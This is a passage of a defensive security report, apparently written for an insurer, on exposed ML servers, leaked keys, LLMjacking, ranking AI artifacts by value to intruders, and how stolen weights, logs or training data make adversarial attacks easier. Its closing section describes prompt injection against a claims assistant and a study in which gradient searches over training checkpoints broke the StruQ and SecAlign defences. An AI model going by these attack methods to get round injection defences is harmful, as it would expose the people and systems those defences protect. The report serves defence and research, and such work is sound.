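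How much a thief could take depended on the server's permissions. If the insurer had given the server access to its whole cloud-storage account rather than just the model files, one stolen credential would have exposed the artifacts on six inventory lines and all 16.6 TB that the provider bills for. The notebook route in the earlier table took four steps and reached less data.

The two attacked flaws left defenders very different amounts of time. According to CrowdSec, version 3.10.0 was released on 20 February 2026, and the first attack it recorded on the partial login came five months later, on 20 July. Over the next two and a half weeks it logged 352 attack signals from 129 internet addresses, mostly aimed at taking over the machine and seldom at stealing data. CrowdSec began looking for this attack only on 24 June, so it would have missed earlier ones. Still, a company that updated its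 software every few months would probably have been safe. With the notification flaw, even a company that updated on the day of publication might have been too late. Prompt updates are therefore not enough for a server with this many connections, and it matters a great deal whether strangers can connect to it.

A company that moved to 3.10.0 in the spring also still had the notification flaw. Anyone checking an MLflow server for these three problems should look for version 3.15.0 or later.

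### What strangers can find without breaking in

Some companies leave their artifacts open to the internet by mistake. In *Silent Sabotage*, Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro scanned the IPv4 internet and found 8,817 container registries that looked private but required no login. About 70% of them (6,259) also seemed to accept uploads. The researchers examined 3,579 registries more closely and found 480 AI-related container images containing 1,453 different models. Some belonged to companies that sell face recognition and traffic surveillance to cities.

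Oliveira and Fiser inferred write access from how the registries responded to different kinds of request, without uploading anything. An independent researcher they cite successfully uploaded harmless images to 3,719 of 4,569 open registries, or 81%, so the 70% figure is plausible and may be low.

MITRE's AI catalogue dates this case to September 2023, but the count must be later, because Oliveira and Fiser compare their results with those from 2023, when Trend Micro had found no AI images at all. Trend Micro has since described the total as double the number it saw in 2023. Part of the increase in AI images may come from a wider search, since the earlier study covered only registries at cloud providers. The figures are now old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count since.

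The security firm Flare scanned images uploaded in November 2025 to Docker Hub, a public container registry, and found 10,456 that contained passwords or keys, according to Briefly's *10K Docker images spray live cloud creds across the internet*. Almost 4,000 of the keys were for language models and other AI services. The owners had meant to publish the images, but not the keys inside them.

Newer counts of exposed AI software are larger. Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, accepts connections only from that computer unless the user changes a setting. Even so, *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, recorded 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts over 293 days. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) covers Ray, the program that spreads AI work over many machines. It reports more than 200,000 exposed Ray servers in one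 passage and more than 230,000 in another, up from a few thousand in early 2024. Ray's developers say it should run only in a strictly controlled network.

Other studies count many programs together. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found 320,102 public services across 15 kinds of language-model software. In July 2026, Censys (2026) previewed an annual report showing that exposures of AI tools had risen more than 60% in nine months. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) gives the underlying counts as about 183,000 addresses with one of 43 AI tools in October 2025 and more than 294,000 nine months later. There is no good public count for MLflow. CrowdSec implies that relatively few MLflow servers are exposed, but gives no number.

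### How scans count, and why the totals disagree

A scanner tries to connect to every IPv4 address on one or more ports, the numbered channels on which programs wait for connections. There are about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough to try them all. If something answers, the scanner compares the reply with what the software it is looking for normally sends.

An open port doesn't prove that a language-model server is running, because other programs can use the same port. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) therefore counted a server only if it gave a reply typical of the software and showed signs of an actual model behind it. The study confirmed only one exposed Ollama server, but it looked at routers and similar equipment, where few people would run a language model. Scanning only the usual port would also miss servers. In Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), more than a quarter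 of the Ollama servers were on other ports.

Honeypots, decoy systems that security researchers set up to attract and study attackers, can distort a count much more. A single one may imitate dozens of programs. In September 2025 Censys found Ollama on 21,100 hosts in one day, over half of them in one of Amazon's networks. More than 70% of the Amazon hosts offered 49 or more services each, which is odd for a real server. At Hetzner, the next largest network, no host offered more than 26. Censys removed every host with more than 45 services, which left 10,600. It then sent those servers two harmless questions, and about 1,500 answered at least one.

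So one company produced totals of 21,100, 10,600 and 1,500 for one program, depending on what it counted. The 1,500 figure probably understates exposure, since some real servers may have been too slow to answer. The 10,600 figure depends on a cut-off that could remove some real servers and keep some decoys.

The overcount can be much larger. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that only about 4,000 of more than 240,000 apparent servers for Confluence, a program for shared documents, were genuine. Labels that mark servers as honeypots may also be unreliable. SANS Internet Storm Center's *The strange case of Great honeypot of China* reports that the search engine Shodan's count of honeypots in one Chinese academic network rose from about 600 to over 7.5 million in about a month, which was probably a false alarm. Lumelsky and Elbaz took their Ray figures from Shodan and say that some of the servers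 are honeypots, but they don't estimate how many, so their total is best read as an upper limit.

Duplicates matter most in long studies. Many home connections change address occasionally, so one computer can appear as several hosts over 293 days. In the SentinelLABS data, 36% of the hosts appeared exactly once, and a lasting core of about 23,000 hosts produced most of the observations. The size of that core is a better guide than the total host count to how many servers an attacker could find on a given day.

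Researchers also count different things. The 2025 study counted services, while Censys counted addresses, each of which can have several services. This may partly explain why the 2025 study found a higher total for 15 kinds of software than Censys found for 43 tools a year later. The Censys comparison over nine months is more useful than either total because it comes from one company's scans, but some of the growth it shows could be new honeypots.

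These totals don't measure how many private models are open to strangers. An exposed Ollama server will often list its models to anyone who asks, but SentinelLABS found that most of these servers run well-known models that anyone can download, such as Llama and Qwen2. The instructions and documents connected to a model may be more sensitive. Almost half the hosts advertised models that could use outside tools, and some seemed set up to search collections of documents.

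One forgotten server matters more to the insurer than the worldwide trend, so the insurer should scan all ports on its own addresses from outside its network, including addresses in cloud accounts that engineers opened for experiments. On the map, it should draw an arrow from the internet to anything that responds. If the MLflow server could be used without a login, a stranger could follow the whole route in the table without ever having seen the notebook.

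### Leaked tokens and impostor pages on model hubs

Public model hubs such as Hugging Face also have private areas, where companies keep models and datasets that only their own staff can open. Programs log in with an access token, a long string that works like a password. Anyone who finds the token can use it from anywhere, and the insurer's firewall would not stop them, because the files are on the hub's servers.

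People leak these tokens in the demonstration apps they publish on the same hubs. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) examined such apps on several hubs and found 3,418 different leaked keys and tokens in 4,846 of them. There are more apps than keys because some apps leaked the same key. One user, for example, had published three apps that all leaked the same OpenAI key. Only 125 of the keys and tokens were for Hugging Face. The others included private encryption keys and logins for cloud services, which may give an intruder more access than a hub account would. Most were in the apps' source code, but the study also found hundreds in container images and a few in logs.

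*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports that Hugging Face scans uploads for secrets. The leaked tokens that remained show that the scanner misses many of them. The insurer therefore can't rely on the hub to catch a careless upload, and should search its employees' public apps and code itself.

A token can also leak from the hub. On 1 June 2024 Hugging Face disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets stored for apps on its Spaces service, and advised users to replace them. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) notes that the disclosure doesn't prove anyone took or used every secret. A company with a map could have seen immediately which of its systems those secrets gave access to.

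Code repositories are a much larger source of leaks. The same paper cites the security firm GitGuardian, which found almost 23.8 million secrets in code published on GitHub during 2024, 25% more than the year before. It also cites academic work showing that many such secrets still work long after publication, so an owner who deletes the file also has to cancel the secret and issue a new one.

In August 2023 a security researcher known as threlfall_hax showed that an attacker may not need a leaked token to reach a company's models. According to MITRE's account, the researcher created organisation pages on Hugging Face in the names of real companies, and employees of those companies asked to join because they thought the pages were the official place to share models. The researcher then had full access to any model the employees uploaded, and could have replaced it with a malicious version.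 The researcher also showed that malware inside a model could give an attacker access to a company's network.

Here the employees would have taken the models outside the company themselves, so a map of the company's own systems would have shown nothing wrong. MITRE doesn't say how many companies or employees were involved, and the exercise shows only that the trick could work. Hugging Face now gives verified organisations a badge, which makes an impostor easier to spot. The badge confirms who runs a page, not that anyone has checked the models on it. It also helps only if employees know to look for it, so the insurer should tell its staff which page is official, or that it doesn't have one.

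## Judging what each artifact is worth to an intruder

The insurer has an inventory and a map, but it can't fix everything at once. It can decide what to fix first by considering what an intruder would do with each artifact. Size is a poor guide, as the claims assistant's small adapter shows. Security researchers disagree, though, about what intruders are after.

### Two views of what intruders want

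One view is that intruders want the machine itself, for its processors, stored credentials and connections to other systems. CrowdSec concluded after watching attacks on MLflow's partial login that the attackers were after the server rather than the experiments stored on it.

The other view is that intruders are after the models and data themselves. Hawkins and Thompson give several reasons why someone might want them. Stealing a model avoids the cost of training one. Private training data may include health records or other personal details, which a criminal could threaten to publish. A thief could also use the stolen model, and they give the example of trading on the predictions of a model that forecasts commodity prices. The list reflects what two professional testers think likely and isn't based on a count of real thefts.

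If intruders mainly want machines and keys, the insurer should first look for stored credentials and cap the spending each one allows. If they mainly want models and data, it should first delete spare copies and restrict who can read the rest.

### Evidence that intruders want machines and keys

According to CrowdSec, 79% of the MLflow attacks were aimed at infrastructure takeover, 17% at preparation for ransomware and 5% at data theft. (These add up to 101%, presumably because of rounding.) If those shares apply to all 352 signals it recorded, only about 18 were attempts to steal data.

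These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The flaw opened the part of MLflow that runs jobs, which is most useful to someone who wants to run their own programs on the machine. An intruder looking for models would get more from a flaw that exposed the registry. CrowdSec also doesn't explain how it determined each attacker's purpose. The public test for the flaw only checks whether the server will list its jobs, and someone planning to steal a model could send the same request as someone planning to mine cryptocurrency. About a third of the targeted organisations were small offices, which may not have had a model worth stealing.

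The campaigns against Ray are better evidence, because researchers could see what the attackers did after breaking in. In the ShadowRay campaign, made public in 2024, attackers used the victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency. Some of those machines also held passwords, access tokens and production models. In the 2025 campaign that Lumelsky and Elbaz described, attackers again mined cryptocurrency and used captured clusters to find and infect more. Processors suitable for AI are expensive to rent, so a criminal can make money from them whatever the victim was training.

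A criminal can also make money from a company's access to somebody else's model. Companies pay for commercial language models by usage, and their programs log in with a key. Anyone who steals the key can use the models at the company's expense. Sysdig, the security firm that named this practice LLMjacking, dates the first documented cases to mid-2024.

The sums have since become large. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMjacking* (2026), published in November with Google's incident-response business Mandiant, describes several cases that Mandiant investigated that year. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges in some of these cases passed $100,000 in a single day, and that the total at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone cut off access. The victims included technology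 companies, retailers, transport companies, and banks or other financial firms, so an insurer is a plausible target.

Once inside, these intruders searched code repositories, access logs and databases for more credentials. An intruder hunting for models would look in many of the same places. So if the insurer finds that somebody has copied its code repository, it can't tell from that alone whether they wanted the training code or a password in a settings file.

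Keys are also easy to sell. Some groups now specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others who resell it, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. The thief doesn't need to know anything about machine learning or find a buyer personally.

In October 2026, at least nine companies that provide tools or computing for AI developers disclosed break-ins. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) reviewed the public reports and found that the intruders shared the aim of finding stored settings, especially keys to AI models. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) counted twenty more related incidents in the following three weeks. In one intrusion that the paper reconstructed, the intruder copied private code repositories and the secrets that the company's build system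 used.

Read and McCarthy also traced the use of one company's key after thieves took it from a supplier. Within half an hour of the reported theft, someone used it to send a single request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. That failed, so they tried another of Anthropic's models, Opus 5.5, which worked. For the next few days the key carried only a trickle of requests, apparently from a program checking that it was still valid. Then somebody tried it on models from many companies. Over the next thirty hours they made about 800,000 requests, or more than seven a second, and about 90% succeeded.

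The thieves first requested a particular model and then tested what else was available, so a key's worth seems to depend on which models it gives access to. It also depends on the limits its owner has set. This key worked through data centres around the world, and the cloud provider slowed down only about 6% of the requests.

Smaller suppliers can expose keys too. Braintrust, whose software evaluates AI systems, stored keys that it needed to test its customers' models. After Braintrust was breached, SecurityWeek reported that at least one customer was affected and three others had seen suspicious jumps in their use of AI services.

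This evidence is biased, because a company is much more likely to notice a stolen key than a stolen model. Using a stolen key adds charges to the company's bill, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out. The reports by Read, McCarthy and Ramati also aren't fully independent of Google's, because all three work for Wiz, a security company that Google owns. The cases show that criminals often steal keys for profit, but they can't show how often intruders take models unnoticed.

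### Evidence that intruders want models and data

The most recent confirmed theft of weights happened at Fireworks AI, one of the nine companies. It runs openly available models for more than 10,000 customers and had two breaches in October 2026.

Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), someone had used the company's internal credentials to read keys and tokens that customers had stored for evaluation jobs. At the time, Fireworks had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets. On 9 November, it reported that the intruder had also obtained account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, datasets and incomplete model weights.

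The second breach came on 24 October, through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. The intruder ran a program on those machines and accessed more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cites a person familiar with the matter as saying the intruder took tens of thousands of files.

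Claims Journal and David report that the first breach exposed the weights, while KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) reports that the second did. It is also unclear whether "incomplete" means checkpoints from unfinished training, which a thief could probably run, or that some of the files were missing, in which case the rest might be useless.

Neither view fully explains the case. Models and data left the company, but Fireworks links the activity to a group that makes its money selling stolen access to language models. The group may have taken the datasets and weights because they were near the keys.

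Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, was one of the affected customers. It had sent Fireworks transcripts of its users' conversations with an AI assistant for a model to sort by topic or use. After a warning on 2 November, Notion's first check found only artificial test data. Four days later Fireworks warned it that customer data might be involved, and the final set contained real transcripts. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the breach affected fewer than 1% of workspaces, and most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them. Even an unlabeled transcript could still expose a password or a client's name if a user had pasted it in.

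Notion hadn't expected Fireworks to have the transcripts. KIberblick reports that Fireworks had promised by contract not to keep data, and quotes Notion's statement that it had learned during the investigation "that data was retained". This is hard to reconcile with Fireworks' own bulletin, which gives no sign that prompts or answers leaked from its model service, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). It is safer for the insurer to assume that a supplier still has whatever it once received.

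Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, lost training data through the same supplier, and this time the thief used it to get into more of the company's systems. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of coding-agent traces, which are records of an AI program's work on users' code. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the users' settings allowed Cursor to train models on the traces. A few traces still contained credentials, which belonged to less than 0.01% of customers. Starting from those, the intruder got into some of Cursor's business tools and copied archived source code and customer-support messages. The intruder later used another stolen credential to plant a malicious program in Cursor's extension store.

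The intruder at Cursor took data made for training a model and profited from the passwords inside. A defender who values a dataset only by what a model could learn from it would overlook the value of those passwords. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder who broke into the company in July 2026 also reached both internal datasets and service credentials.

The 2022 theft from NovelAI is a clearer case of a stolen model. NovelAI sells a service that writes stories and generates images. In October of that year someone broke in and took source code and models, which soon appeared on file-sharing networks. Anyone with a good enough graphics card could then run the company's image generator without paying. NovelAI had built that generator by training Stable Diffusion, an openly available model, on further images, so the thief gained mostly the company's additions.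 NovelAI later released newer models, but it could never recall the copies.

Some people steal the knowledge of how to train models instead of the models themselves. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files to a personal account while working with technology companies in China. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train large models. They would have helped a competitor build the machines to train its own models, and keep building them. That could be worth more than a stolen model, even though the files wouldn't have let anyone run a Google model immediately. Ding had permission to read the files, so the case is evidence about motive rather than about break-ins.

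Training data can also reveal a company's plans. In spring 2026 Mercor, which hires specialists to write training and test material for AI laboratories, suffered a breach that it linked to a tampered release of LiteLLM, an open-source package for connecting programs to language models. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data. Training and test material can show what a laboratory wants its next model to learn and how it will judge success. A supplier that works for several laboratories may hold such clues about all of them.

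Intruders can also use stolen access to imitate a model through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Read and McCarthy, two of the companies breached in October, OpenCode and CommandCode, blamed their incidents on distillation attempts. If the companies are right, some buyers of stolen keys want an inexpensive imitation of a model they could never download.

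Both views are therefore partly right, because they describe different intruders. The profit-seeking criminals in the 2026 cases mostly went after keys, which they can sell within hours. Extortion groups want data that would embarrass the owner or harm its customers. Competitors and those working for them have the strongest reason to take weights or training methods, and they also have good reason to keep the theft secret.

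### A method for ranking artifacts

The insurer can rank its artifacts by asking four questions about each one. It scores each of the first three answers from 0 to 3 and adds the scores. The fourth answer helps it check whether the total makes sense.

**What would it cost to recreate?** This is what an outsider would have to spend to get the same artifact, or a good substitute, without stealing it. The insurer scores the cost 0 if there is none, 1 for up to $10,000, 2 for up to $250,000 and 3 for anything more.

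**How much harm would disclosure do?** A score of 3 means lasting harm to many customers or loss of control over other systems. A score of 2 means a serious but limited loss, such as a rise in fraud. A score of 1 means little more than embarrassment.

**How easily could someone sell it or use it for extortion?** Keys are easy to sell. Private letters have few buyers, but a criminal can demand money not to publish them. A half-finished model may be useless for either purpose.

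An artifact's score is probably too high if nobody at the insurer can name the kind of intruder who would want it and say what that intruder would do with it.

The cost question needs some care with models. Suppose each photograph takes up 3 MB. The 900 GB at the labelling firm is then

900,000 MB ÷ 3 MB = 300,000 photographs.

If the firm charges $2 for each, the labels cost $600,000. Training is far cheaper. With eight processors running for three days at $3 an hour each, one run of the repair-cost model costs

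8 × 72 hours × $3 = $1,728.

Even forty such runs cost only about $69,000, but the model still scores 3 because an outsider would also have to pay for the labels. A thief who takes only the weights gets most of the benefit of that labelling, but would also need the photographs and bills to retrain the model easily when repair prices go up.

A stolen key costs its owner the price of everything an intruder can buy with it before someone cancels it. At $100,000 a day, the rate in the worst of Google's cases, a key stolen on Friday evening and cancelled on Monday morning would cost about $250,000. A monthly spending limit of $500 would cap the loss at $500, or $1,000 if the weekend fell across the end of a month, as long as the limit takes effect immediately. Some services only send a warning when spending passes the limit, so the insurer should find out whether its service actually stops the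 spending.

### The insurer's ranking

The insurer's inventory didn't list keys separately, because engineers had left them inside notebooks, settings files and run records. The insurer now adds a line for them. Its engineers also use a commercial language model to help write code, through an account with no spending limit.

| Artifact | Size | Cost | Harm | Sale or extortion | Total | Who would want it |
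|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud logins and model-service keys | A few KB | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | Resellers of access, almost any intruder |
| Claims manual and past letters | 25 GB | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | Extortion groups |
| Claim photographs, repair bills and test set | 12 TB | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | Extortion groups, competitors |
| Repair-cost model | 48 GB | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Fraudsters, competitors |
| Logs of customers' photographs and estimates | 1.5 TB | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Extortion groups, fraudsters |
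| Claims-assistant adapter | 168 MB | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Scammers imitating the insurer, competitors |
| Three abandoned checkpoints | 2.94 TB | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | Someone looking for text from old letters |
| Training code and run records, without keys | 32 GB | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Intruders planning their next step |
| Assistant's base model | 140 GB | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nobody |

An organisation has to rank the parts of an AI system separately, as the claims assistant shows. Its base model is the largest part but scores 0, because a thief gains nothing by copying a public file. The much smaller adapter scores 5. A scammer could use it to write convincing letters in the insurer's style. It may also be able to reproduce parts of real letters, because language models sometimes memorise passages from their training text.

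The letters themselves rank higher still. They discuss injuries, disputes and payments, and an intruder who has them can read those details directly instead of trying to extract them from a model. They could also be used to train a new adapter. The keys rank highest. They take up almost no space, but an intruder could use them to run up a bill in a weekend that exceeds what the adapter cost to make.

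The base model is worth nothing to an intruder who copies it, but one who changes the file could affect every letter the assistant writes. The insurer therefore needs a separate ranking for tampering.

The checkpoints are almost as lopsided. They take up 2.94 TB and cost a lot to produce, but the insurer abandoned the training run because the results weren't good enough, and few people would pay to repeat it. They score three points mostly because the model may have memorised some of the letters. The insurer has no use for the checkpoints, so it could remove that risk by deleting them.

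Copies should get the same score as the original, so the container image that includes the repair-cost model scores 6, and the photographs at the labelling firm score 7. A laptop or a backup gets the score of the most valuable thing on it. The backup of the repository scores 9 if it contains an old settings file with a working password.

### Where the ranking can mislead

The scores are judgements, so a gap of one point means little. It helps if two people score the list separately, perhaps an engineer and a claims manager. Where they differ by two or more points, one of them usually knows something the other doesn't. The engineer may not realise that the letters mention medical details, and the claims manager may not know that a short line of text in a settings file can let an intruder start a hundred expensive machines.

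The ranking would be different for another company. If an AI laboratory has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and keeps its weights secret, those weights would score 3 on cost and probably 3 on harm. Foreign governments could be among those who want them, and they have more money and patience than the thieves who resell keys. The laboratory's training methods would also rank far above the insurer's, as the Ding case suggests. A company that uses only unmodified, openly available models may have only keys and customer data near the top.

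A ranking by value also ignores how easily an intruder can reach each artifact, so the insurer should compare it with the map. The intruder who found the notebook could reach the photographs, the repair-cost model and several keys. Once the insurer has dealt with the shared research login, that intruder could reach only the model (which scores 6), the adapter (5) and the run records (2).

The vector database would still be open to the whole office, and the claims manual and letters in it have the second-highest score on the list. It looked minor by size because it takes up only about 0.15% of the insurer's cloud storage. The insurer should fix it next, after the research login.

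## How found artifacts make later attacks on a model stronger

The repair-cost model scored 6 in the insurer's ranking partly because a fraudster could use a copy of it to cheat the live service. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) describes stealing a model as a step towards evasion, which means giving the model inputs that it gets wrong, rather than as the attacker's end goal. This fits the fraudster well, but it is too sweeping because some thieves only want to sell what they take. An intruder can get some of this benefit without the whole model, since even a few lines from a settings file can make a later attack easier.

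### What the weights let an attacker calculate

To a model, a photograph is a long list of numbers that give the brightness of each colour at each point. Reviews such as *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) describe the attacker's goal as finding an input close to the original that the model labels wrongly. One common way to write the search is

maximise L(f(x + d), y), with |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

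Here x is the original photograph and y is its correct label. The attacker adds a change, d, and f(x + d) is the model's answer to the altered photograph. L, the loss, measures how wrong that answer is. The condition keeps the change small by limiting dᵢ, the change to the number in position i, to at most ε in either direction.

A model with only two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it labels damage "severe" if the following score is above zero, and "minor" otherwise:

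score = 3a − b − 1.

The input a measures how crumpled the metal looks and b measures how even the paint looks, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An honest photograph of a small dent has a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, so its score is

(3 × 0.4) − 0.5 − 1 = −0.3,

and the model correctly answers "minor". The fraudster wants "severe", but can change each input by at most 0.1 before somebody notices. A fraudster who has the weights, 3 and −1, can see that raising a and lowering b both increase the score. The altered photograph has a = 0.5 and b = 0.4:

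(3 × 0.5) − 0.4 − 1 = 0.1.

The model now outputs "severe". Without the weights, the fraudster has to guess which way to push each input. There are four combinations of up and down, and only this one works. Raising both inputs, for example, gives a score of −0.1.

Four combinations are easy to try, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, which is far too many to try every combination. If a model simply adds up its inputs with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative, changing every number slightly in the right direction moves the score about 388 times as far (the square root of 150,528) as changing them by the same amount in random directions typically would. A change too faint to see can therefore be enough to alter the model's answer.

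Real networks are more complicated, so nobody can read the right directions straight from the weights, but software can use the weights to calculate them. It computes the gradient, a list of slopes that show how the loss responds to a small change in each input. The slopes shift as the photograph changes, so stronger attacks take several small steps and recalculate after each one. A thief with a stolen copy can do all of this where the insurer can't see the attempts or limit their number.

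### Attacking without the weights

An outsider can estimate the slopes if the service returns scores. In the two-input example, this takes three queries: one for the original photograph and one for each input, with only that input changed slightly. The same approach would take 150,529 queries for the full-sized photograph, although practical methods need far fewer. If the service returns only a label, the attacker can still search for the point where the label changes, but each answer gives less information. All these queries go through the insurer's systems, where somebody may notice them.

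The attacker can avoid most queries with a transfer attack, which means training a stand-in model, attacking that, and hoping the result also fools the real one. The stand-in's weights can be wrong, as long as they lead the attacker to change each input in the right direction. If its weights for a and b were 2 and −2, the fraudster would make the same changes as before and succeed. If they were 2.5 and 0.5, the fraudster would raise b instead of lowering it, and the attack would fail.

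An intruder who finds only the architecture or the training data still gains an advantage, because models with similar designs and data often rely on similar features. An attack that works on one is therefore more likely to work on another. Success isn't guaranteed, as *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out, and other known black-box attacks generally don't guarantee it either.

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested three attacks on five detectors of faked faces. All three attacks succeeded more often when they used the target detector's own weights than when they used a detector with a different architecture. The strongest attack's success rate fell from 99.6% with the target's weights to 89.8% with the other detector. The two weaker attacks lost more, falling from 71.7% to 56.5% and from 85.8% to 59.9%.

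All five detectors were trained on the same collection of images, so the transfer figures apply to an attacker who already has the training data. Serrano and colleagues also report success rates of 65% to 67% for the strongest attack on images from another collection. But they didn't train any stand-ins on different data, so the study doesn't measure how well an attacker without the original images would do.

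*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) compared seven image models on four sets of medical images. Multi-step attacks that used the target's weights succeeded at least 97.7% of the time. Attacks built on a single stand-in model and transferred to the target succeeded about 81% of the time on average, and combining several stand-ins raised this to 92.3%. Transfer rates varied widely, and attacks between models of an older type succeeded only 52.8% of the time on chest X-rays.

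These figures are less convincing than they look. The study used models trained on everyday photographs and didn't train them further on medical images, so the models were probably wrong about many images before anyone altered them. It counted any wrong answer after the change as a success. Such errors could also explain why success hardly depended on the size of the change.

An outsider can sometimes do better by attacking the target directly than by using a stand-in. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025), attacks on a face-recognition model with known weights had success rates mostly above 90%. Transfer attacks on other models did worse than black-box attacks aimed directly at those models, because the direct attacks used more information about the target.

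### How much each artifact helps

The table ranks artifacts by how much they usually help an attacker, from least to most. The ranking is a judgement, and some of the cases below don't fit it.

| Artifact | What an attacker can do with it | What the attacker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and family | Practise on a public relative of the model | The effect of the company's own training |
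| Output scores in logs | See what raises or lowers a score, train a copy | The model's design and original data |
| Label list | Choose which wrong answer to aim for | How the model tells the labels apart |
| Configuration and system prompt | Recreate the conditions in which the model runs | The weights |
| Training data | Train a close stand-in | The exact result of the company's training |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Attack earlier versions of the same model | The last stage of training |
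| Final weights | Calculate and test attacks on the exact model | Knowledge of any checks outside the model |

Most of the middle rows describe what the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls grey-box access, which it ranks between black-box and white-box access. The attacker knows the architecture or has similar training data but doesn't have the weights.

The name of a model can be enough to start an attack. In a 2020 exercise that MITRE records, a Microsoft team identified the public model behind a new product and downloaded it. The team then built a system that kept altering an image, in ways people couldn't see, until the model got it wrong.

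Scores can help attackers much more than their place in the table suggests. In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that Proofpoint's email filter was writing its model's scores into email headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. According to MITRE, the researchers sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores. They chose one score, which ran from about 1 to 999 and was higher for safer messages, and trained a small neural network to predict it from an email's words. They learned from this copy which words raised or lowered the score, and used that to write malicious emails that got past the real filter.

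MITRE doesn't mention any access to Proofpoint's weights or training data, and gives no success rate. The leak has its own CVE entry, NVD's *CVE-2019-20634*. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE lists its severity as 3.7 out of 10, which is low, in *CVE-2019-20634* (2020). A company that fixed its most severe flaws first might have left this one for months.

An attacker with the insurer's logs would not even need to query the model, because the logs already pair customers' photographs with the model's estimates. Logs can also reveal how a system combines its models. When researchers at Skylight Cyber turned on detailed logging in Cylance's malware detector, they learned how it scored files and found a second model that could override the first. They then got the second model to classify malware as safe by adding features of harmless files to it.

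A label list is most useful to an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer. MITRE's red team queried a commercial face-identification service to learn which people it could recognise. The team then trained a substitute model on public data and used it to design a printed pattern that made the service misidentify someone. An intruder who found the label list in a configuration file could skip those queries.

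Configuration files can also describe the features a model uses. Kaspersky's researchers attacked one of the company's own malware detectors without access to its weights. They learned which features it used by studying the part of the program that runs on customers' computers, then trained a substitute model and altered malware to evade it. Most of the altered files also evaded the real detector.

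A language model's system prompt helps an attacker in a similar way. An attacker who knows it can test an attack under the instructions the live assistant follows, and doesn't need to find an attack that works under many possible instructions.

### Training data and the Azure exercise

In 2020, Microsoft's red team set out to disrupt an internal service on Azure, the company's cloud platform. According to MITRE, the team entered the network with a valid account. It then took the service's model file and training data and built its attack offline.

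Anderson's (2021) talk, *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, appears to discuss the same exercise. According to Dark Reading's report on the talk, *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models*, the model decided which physical machine should run each program people requested through a web portal. The team found that anyone could read the training data and key parts of the system that collected it, and this was enough to build a rough copy of the model.

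The team used the copy to find requests that would make the service put too much work on one machine. It then logged in through a different account, made those requests and ran demanding programs. This cut off service to other programs on the same machine. Working offline mattered because the team didn't know what logging or monitoring protected the live model.

The two accounts differ on what the team had. MITRE reports that the team found the model file, whereas Dark Reading describes a copy that was probably not identical to the original. If Dark Reading is right, the exercise is evidence that training data helps attackers but shows little about stolen weights, and a company that guarded its model file but let every employee read the training data would have been open to the same attack. Neither account gives a success rate.

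Anderson concluded that ordinary access control and permissions are still the most important protection for systems like this one.

### Checkpoints and defended language models

The insurer's claims assistant reads letters from strangers, so an attacker could hide an instruction in a letter and hope the model obeys it. This is called prompt injection. One defence is to train the model further so that it follows the user's instructions and ignores any in the documents it reads.

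In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (first titled *Alignment Under Pressure*), Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) tested two such defences, StruQ and SecAlign, on three openly available models. For each model, they took 50 prompts and planted in each an instruction to print a particular word. They then used the model's gradients to search for extra text that would make the model follow that instruction.

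Using the final weights alone, the standard search succeeded on only 6% of prompts against the Llama 3 model with SecAlign, and much more computing time helped only a little. A developer could have concluded from that result that the defence worked.

Checkpoints from the defence training made the attack more successful. Yang and colleagues started with an early checkpoint, when an attacker can still get the model to follow planted instructions fairly easily. Each later checkpoint differs only slightly from the one before, so an attack on one is a good starting point for the next. By attacking the checkpoints in order, the researchers achieved success rates on the final model of up to 96% against SecAlign and 100% against StruQ.

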